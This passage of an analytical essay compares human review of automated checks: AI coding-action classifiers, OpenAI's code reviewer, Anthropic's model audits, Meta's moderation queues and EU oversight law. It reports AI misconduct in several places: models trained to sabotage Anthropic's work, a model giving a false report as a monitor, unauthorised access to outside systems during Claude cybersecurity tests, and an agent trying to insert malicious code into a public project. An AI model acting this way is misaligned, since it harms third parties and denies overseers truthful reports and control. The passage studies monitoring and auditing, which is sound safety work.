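$$p\,S - V - (1-p)\,F,$$

where $p$ is the chance that the finding is correct, $S$ is the cost it would save, $V$ is the cost of checking it and $F$ is the damage done by a false alarm. Suppose that checking takes 5 minutes and a false alarm costs another 10. A bug that would waste an hour is worth reporting if the finding has more than a 21% chance of being right. For a bug that would waste only 10 minutes, the chance has to exceed 75%.

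The reviewer comments on 36% of the changes written entirely by Codex's cloud version, and 46% of those comments lead to a change in the code, compared with 53% of its comments on changes written by people. These rates suggest that many of the comments are useful, but they do not measure the bugs the reviewer fails to report. OpenAI knowingly accepted more unreported bugs in exchange for fewer false alarms. Trębacz and colleagues warn teams not to treat a review without comments as proof that the code is safe.

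Anthropic's audits assess a whole model rather than a single action or code change. Before a release, an automated agent tests the model in many simulated situations, scores the transcripts and writes a summary. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) tested a lighter version of this process on five models, including three trained for the study to sabotage Anthropic's work. The automated summary and average scores exposed only one of the three. A human auditor who used the agent's results, but was not told which models were which, correctly identified all five within two hours.

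The software had scored nearly all the transcripts correctly, but averaging the scores hid the evidence. Suppose 10 of a model's 2,000 transcripts show blatant sabotage and score 10, while the rest average 3. The overall average is 3.035, barely different from a harmless model's. The human auditor found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

Better software could do part of this by reporting the worst transcripts alongside the average. Someone would still have to decide what those transcripts meant, because the two harmless models sometimes behaved badly too. One of them gave a clearly false report while acting as a monitor. The auditor noticed this but found no further clear evidence, and put the chance that either model was a saboteur below 50%.

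The test was small, with five models and one auditor, who does the same job in Anthropic's real audits. The three saboteurs had not been trained to hide what they did. The task was also harder than usual in one respect, because the harmless models misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models do. The average scores of all three saboteurs would have been enough to distinguish them from the released Claude Sonnet 4.5.

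Automated searches can also miss cases. In 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet, and found three incidents of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The automated search had missed another set of transcripts from tests with internet access. Staff came across these in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluator, and found a fourth incident among them. A random audit of the 141,000 transcripts could not have revealed the fourth incident, because they did not include the missed set.

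### Meta's review queue

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, gets far more cases than its reviewers can read, so it has to rank them. Facebook's *How We Review Content* (2020) explains that software may remove a post that it rates as almost certain to break the rules, while less certain cases go into a queue for people. On a page updated in November 2024, Meta says the order depends on how severe the harm could be, how quickly people are sharing the post, and how likely it is to break the rules.

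*Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) describes a measure from earlier research on Meta's system that combines severity and reach:

$$\text{integrity value} = (\text{predicted future views} + \text{constant}) \times \text{severity}.$$

Suppose the constant is 1,000. A mildly harmful post with a severity of 1 and 50,000 expected views has a value of 1 × (50,000 + 1,000) = 51,000. A much worse post with a severity of 10 and 2,000 expected views has a value of 10 × (2,000 + 1,000) = 30,000, so the mild post comes first. If, a day later, the mild post has only 10,000 expected views left and the severe one has 1,500, their values are 11,000 and 25,000, and the severe post comes first. The constant keeps severe posts in the ranking even if hardly anyone is likely to see them.

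Review time matters as well. *QUEST*, a paper by Facebook researchers (Makhijani, Shah and colleagues, 2021), describes a simulator of the review system that values each review by the bad experiences it prevents relative to the effort it takes. This resembles the earlier rule of ranking items by expected gain per minute.

A strict ranking can leave minor cases waiting indefinitely. For one queue with a deadline, the researchers tested a priority score of

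$$p_{\text{escalate}} + \alpha\,w(t),$$

where $p_{\text{escalate}}$ is the predicted chance that the case will need escalation and $w(t)$ rises with the time it has waited. In the simulation, increasing $\alpha$ meant fewer missed deadlines but slower handling of the urgent cases.

Decisions also take longer when reviewers are busier. In another simulation, moving one queue to a different office raised the share of time reviewers spent on cases from 96.4% to 99.6%, and the average time to a decision rose from about 3 minutes to 22.

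While a post is still online, the automated decision is in effect to leave it up, so the likelihood that the post breaks the rules is the chance that this decision is wrong. Ranking posts by likelihood, severity and reach therefore works much like Chow's rule, and neither accounts for reviewers' mistakes. Facebook has estimated reviewers' error rates and used them to combine several people's decisions, but the ranking formulas that Makhijani and colleagues describe do not include those rates.

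If software has already removed a post, the likely mistake is a wrongful removal, so a high likelihood of violation is a reason not to review it. An error predictor of the kind tested on moderation models could rank both removed posts and posts still online. Meta has instead used separate queues for possible wrongful removals. Meta's *Reviewing high-impact content accurately via our cross-check system* describes one such queue for certain prominent accounts, which Meta has ranked since 2020 mostly by the risk of a wrongful removal.

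An item ranked low in a queue can go without human review. In a case recorded by CYRILLA, a database of digital-rights cases, a news outlet's post entered another such queue after it was removed. It received no further human review because Meta had allocated limited capacity to the post's market and other posts had higher priority scores.

### Stakes, reversibility and delay

The policies differ partly because their mistakes have different consequences.

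| Policy | Unit of review | Can a mistake be undone? | Cost of waiting | What reaches a person |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Auto-review and auto mode | One action | Sometimes not | The agent stops work | Questions after a block, and sessions with repeated blocks |
| OpenAI's code reviewer | One finding | Usually, if someone finds the bug before release | The code change is held up | Findings judged worth a programmer's time |
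| Anthropic's model audit | A whole model | Only partly, once people have used the model | The release is held up | The most worrying transcripts |
| Meta's queue | One post | Removals can be, but not views | More people see a harmful post | Posts with the most expected harm for the effort |

Meta can remove a doubtful post first and have someone check it later, because it can restore the post. A coding agent's check has to come before the action, because a deleted database may be impossible to restore. Waiting for that check can delay the work, so both coding tools refuse the action and let the agent try something else while the user is away.

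Published measurements support some of these choices better than others. Anthropic's error rates show both the benefits and the drawbacks of its classifier's second stage. There is also some evidence for giving the classifier more facts, such as whether a repository is public. After Anthropic made changes of this kind, the miss rate on synthetic attacks devised by Apollo Research, a safety organisation, fell from 12% to 7%.

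The evidence on what else the classifier should see is mixed. Anthropic hides the results of the agent's commands from the classifier, partly to keep out injected instructions, and reports that showing it those results and the agent's own messages made it worse at catching overeager actions. In contrast, Yang and colleagues found that showing the results to a range of models cut the miss rate for job cancellations from 60% to 4% when the request stated its limits. The results helped because a command to cancel a job may contain only a number, and the owner's name appears in an earlier result. They did not test whether injected text would then mislead the check.

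Other choices rest mainly on judgement. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic reports testing its limit of three consecutive blocks against two or five. Makhijani and colleagues publish curves for Meta's trade-offs, but they produced the curves from simulations and disguised the scales to protect company data.

The largest gap in the evidence is how well people review the cases they receive. Claude Code users approve nearly every prompt in ordinary use. They may read more carefully after the software has blocked three actions in a row, but Anthropic does not report how often they then stop a harmful action.

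## Reasons for human review other than accuracy

The earlier sections evaluated human review by the errors it corrects and adds. Some arguments for keeping people involved apply even when people are less accurate than the automated check.

### Questions about what people want

Jain and colleagues argue that people are by definition more accurate than AI about human preferences. For example, users' own opinions settle whether they find a reply condescending, and a model can only predict those opinions. Values also change over time, and Jain and colleagues doubt that an AI could work out what people want in a completely new situation without asking them.

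People have special authority on questions of preference only when the preferences are their own. When Shi and colleagues asked committees of lay raters which of two chatbot replies another person had preferred, the committees did no better than guessing. Similarly, a reviewer has no special authority on whether a post breaks a platform's written rule, although the platform's users might have some on whether the rule is too strict.

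Accuracy scores can be misleading when opinion defines the answer. Suppose 60% of a platform's users find a joke acceptable and 40% don't. If a test counts the majority view as correct, an automated check that predicts that view will score 100% on this item, while randomly chosen users will average 60%, even though none of them has made a mistake.

Adding reviewers does not fix this. A majority of three randomly chosen users would accept the joke about 65% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98% of the time. The larger committee more reliably identifies what most users think, but its verdict does not show that 40% of users object. A team that wants to use the joke in a product for schools may care more about those objections than about the majority view.

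### Separating disagreement from noise

Reviewers also disagree because they guess, get tired or misread the item. A team can estimate how much of the disagreement has these causes by asking the same reviewers about the same items again a few weeks later.

Suppose reviewer $j$ flags an item with probability $q_j$ each time, and $p$ is the average of $q_j$ across reviewers. Two randomly chosen reviewers disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$. A single reviewer contradicts their own earlier answer with probability $2q_j(1-q_j)$. The difference between the first figure and the average of the second is

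$$2p(1-p) - \mathbb{E}\big[2q_j(1-q_j)\big] = 2\,\mathrm{Var}(q_j),$$

which is zero if all reviewers have the same tendency to flag the item, and grows as their lasting views diverge.

If 40% of answers flag an item, two reviewers disagree 48% of the time. If reviewers change their own answers 10% of the time when asked again, the other 38 points, about four-fifths of the disagreement, reflect lasting differences between people. If they change their answers 45% of the time, only 3 points do, and the team should write clearer instructions or collect more votes. The calculation assumes that people don't remember their first answers, because remembering would make them look more consistent than they are.

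Reviewers may disagree consistently because one of them is mistaken. One reviewer may always misread the policy in the same way, or may not know that a phrase is a slur. The team can supply the missing fact or the exact wording of the rule and ask again. If that resolves the disagreement, it was probably about the facts or the rule. Otherwise, it is more likely to be about values. Written reasons also help, because someone can check whether a command deletes a shared folder but can't look up whether a joke about a funeral is disrespectful.

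This takes too much work to do for every item. If 30 people judge 20 items twice, they make 1,200 judgements, so the exercise suits a type of question that will come up again. The team then has to decide whose view should count, which it can't determine by measurement.

Once people have made that decision, software can often apply it. A random sample of about 400 users is enough to estimate the share who object to a type of joke to within about 5 percentage points, and an automated check could then apply the resulting rule to millions of jokes. Jain and colleagues similarly expect that even if AI raters do all the rating during training, people would still provide the judgements used to train and test those raters, or write the rules they follow. The argument from values therefore supports asking people about rules and new kinds of case much more than it supports having them read every item.

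### Shared blind spots

A language model that checks another model may have learned from much of the same text and similar feedback, so it may overlook the same harms. Shi and colleagues found that the errors of the two models they compared were more alike than the errors of people and a model. A less accurate human reviewer can therefore be a better second check than a more accurate model.

Suppose an agent attempts 100 harmful actions. Eighty are of kinds that current models recognise, and the automated check catches 95% of them. The other 20 are of a kind that no current model recognises, so the check catches 76 actions in total and misses 24. A second model that is just as good, and makes independent errors on the familiar kinds, would catch about 4 of the 24. A person who catches only 40% of harmful actions, whatever their kind, would catch about 10 of the 24.

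The person is the better second check only if they catch more than about 16% of the 24 missed actions. Anthropic's testers caught 5% of the commands its classifier had missed. At that rate, the person would catch about one of the 24, and the second model would be the better choice. A team should therefore measure how many of the check's misses its reviewers catch before choosing them for their independence.

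Average accuracy is even less informative when an attacker chooses the cases. An attacker who finds one type of action that the check always approves can use it repeatedly, however well the check does on ordinary traffic. If human reviewers have different weaknesses from the check, the attacker must fool both. Jain and colleagues suggest that a team of people and AI might be harder to exploit for this reason. They also warn that an AI rater could deliberately sabotage the rating process, whereas societies have long experience of guarding against dishonest people. They do not test either argument, and people have well-known weaknesses, such as giving in to pressure.

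According to the *Incident Report* from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent that AISI was testing in July 2026 tried to add malicious code to a public software project, and a human maintainer refused to approve it. This case shows that a person can stop a harmful change in real conditions. It is weak evidence of how often people would do so, because one success in one attempt is compatible with any detection rate above about 5%. It also doesn't show that an automated check would have failed, since nobody reports testing one on the same change. AISI warns that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

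The institute's own security monitoring first exposed the agent's activity by detecting unusual network traffic. A traffic monitor also has different blind spots from a language model, as do fixed rules and, to a lesser extent, models from other developers. The need for independence is therefore a reason to use varied checks, and human review is one of several options.

### What EU law requires

Two European provisions are often cited as reasons to keep a person involved. Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk AI systems, including some used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers automated decisions about individuals. A monitor that blocks a coding agent's commands would usually fall outside both.

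*Article 14*, as amended in July 2026 and shown on the European Commission's page, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output, stay aware of their own tendency to over-rely on it, override it in any particular situation and stop it. The amount of oversight should match the system's risks, autonomy and context.

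None of this requires a person to approve each output. Recital 73, an explanatory passage in the Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, refers to helping overseers decide "if, when and how to intervene". Selective review therefore seems compatible with Article 14, as long as overseers can reach any case and reverse the result.

Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database, is the exception. No one may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this rule for policing, migration, border control and asylum where applying it would be disproportionate.

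Article 14 does not apply yet. The amending law on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, applies it from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product-safety law. Systems already on the market by their start date are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

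Article 22, which has applied since May 2018, is stricter about individual cases. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, calls this a general ban with exceptions. An organisation may automate such a decision if a contract makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it. Under the first two exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the result.

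Whether selective review is lawful under Article 22 therefore depends on the exceptions. If one applies, a lender could automate most decisions and have staff review those that customers contest. If none applies, the lender can't automate even the decisions with the highest confidence scores. A token human approval doesn't change this, because official guidance requires human involvement to be meaningful. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it.

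Review on request can be a useful way to choose cases, because applicants may know facts that the software lacks. But it misses people who don't know they can object or don't have the time.

The European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 in November 2025. EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, found in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that an early compromise text from the Council, which represents member states, appeared to drop that change. The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026, but White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the European Parliament had yet to agree its own. The existing Article 22 therefore remained in force.

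### Can oversight rules make things worse?

The policy scholar Ben Green surveyed 41 policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021). Green argues that the policies rely on people to spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people mostly can't do. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes a flawed algorithm look safe enough to adopt, and that when it does harm, the agency and the vendor can blame the official who was supposed to catch the mistake.

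On this view, a weak reviewer is worse than having no reviewer, because the agency might have rejected the algorithm without the promise of human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, makes a similar criticism of recent US policy, where keeping a person in the loop is becoming the default safeguard.

Other researchers treat poor oversight as a problem that better design can solve. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) builds on four conditions that Sterz and colleagues set out for an effective overseer. The person needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their own actions (which fatigue can weaken), and the motivation to do the job properly. A user asked to approve an unexplained command for the fiftieth time that day has the power to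 intervene but may lack the other three.

In a series of workshops, Faas and colleagues asked four groups of three psychologists or computer scientists to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds each. Participants often tried to check every test, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about looking for errors where they knew the AI was weak, or concentrating on borderline grades. This somewhat supports selective review, but the workshops gathered experiences and design ideas and did not test whether the resulting designs catch more errors.

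Green doubts that better design will be enough and proposes institutional checks instead. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, it would have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public could then review and reject the proposal.

The evidence from courts and child protection supports this demand for proof more than it supports a general claim that people can't oversee algorithms. Most of the bail judges did worse than the algorithm they were free to overrule, while the Colorado social workers made better choices when they could see a risk score. Professionals made the final decision in both cases, so a rule requiring that would not have distinguished between them.

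Regulators could ask for similar proof under Article 14. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests ranging from simple checklists to costly experiments on whether oversight is effective. An inspector with a checklist could confirm that a stop button exists and that staff have been trained, but only an experiment, perhaps with planted faults, could show how often staff notice problems.

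### Responsibility for a policy or approval of each case

Calls for human accountability often combine two requirements. One is that a named person answers for how the system makes decisions, including its thresholds, its error rates and the choice to keep using it. The other is that a person approves each decision. An organisation can meet either requirement without the other. For example, hundreds of staff may approve cases under a policy that nobody in particular is responsible for.

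The choice has a large effect on how staff spend their review time. Suppose an agency makes 10,000 decisions a month and its staff have 100 hours to review them. If staff must approve every case, they have 36 seconds for each. If a manager is responsible for the policy instead, staff could spend ten minutes on each of 600 cases: 200 chosen by a router, 300 chosen at random and 100 appeals.

Assume that in 36 seconds, reviewers correct 10% of the check's errors and overturn 1% of its correct decisions. In ten minutes, they correct 80% and overturn 5%. The check is wrong on 30% of the cases the router selects.

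| | Approve every case | Review the router's 200 cases |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time per case | 36 seconds | 10 minutes |
| Errors corrected | 50 | 48 |
| Correct decisions overturned | 95 | 7 |
| Change in correct decisions | −45 | +41 |

Both arrangements correct about the same number of errors, but having reviewers approve every case adds far more new ones. The selective policy also leaves 400 reviews for measuring the check and hearing appeals. The agency would need about 1,670 hours a month, or roughly 11 full-time reviewers, to spend ten minutes on each of the 10,000 cases. It would need twice as many reviewers if two people had to confirm each case separately, as with biometric matches.

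An organisation may still have good reasons to require a person to approve each case. Someone facing deportation may reasonably want a person to consider their circumstances, even if software would make fewer mistakes on average. Other decisions, such as whether to release a new AI model, are rare enough for people to examine each one properly. In both situations, the organisation has to provide enough reviewers for its cases or take on fewer cases. Requiring approval without enough reviewers leads to the 36-second approvals that Green warns about.

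Making one person responsible for the policy can also become a formality. That person needs the power to change the thresholds or switch the system off, and audit results that show what the check is missing. Without these, they are in much the same position as a user approving commands they don't understand.
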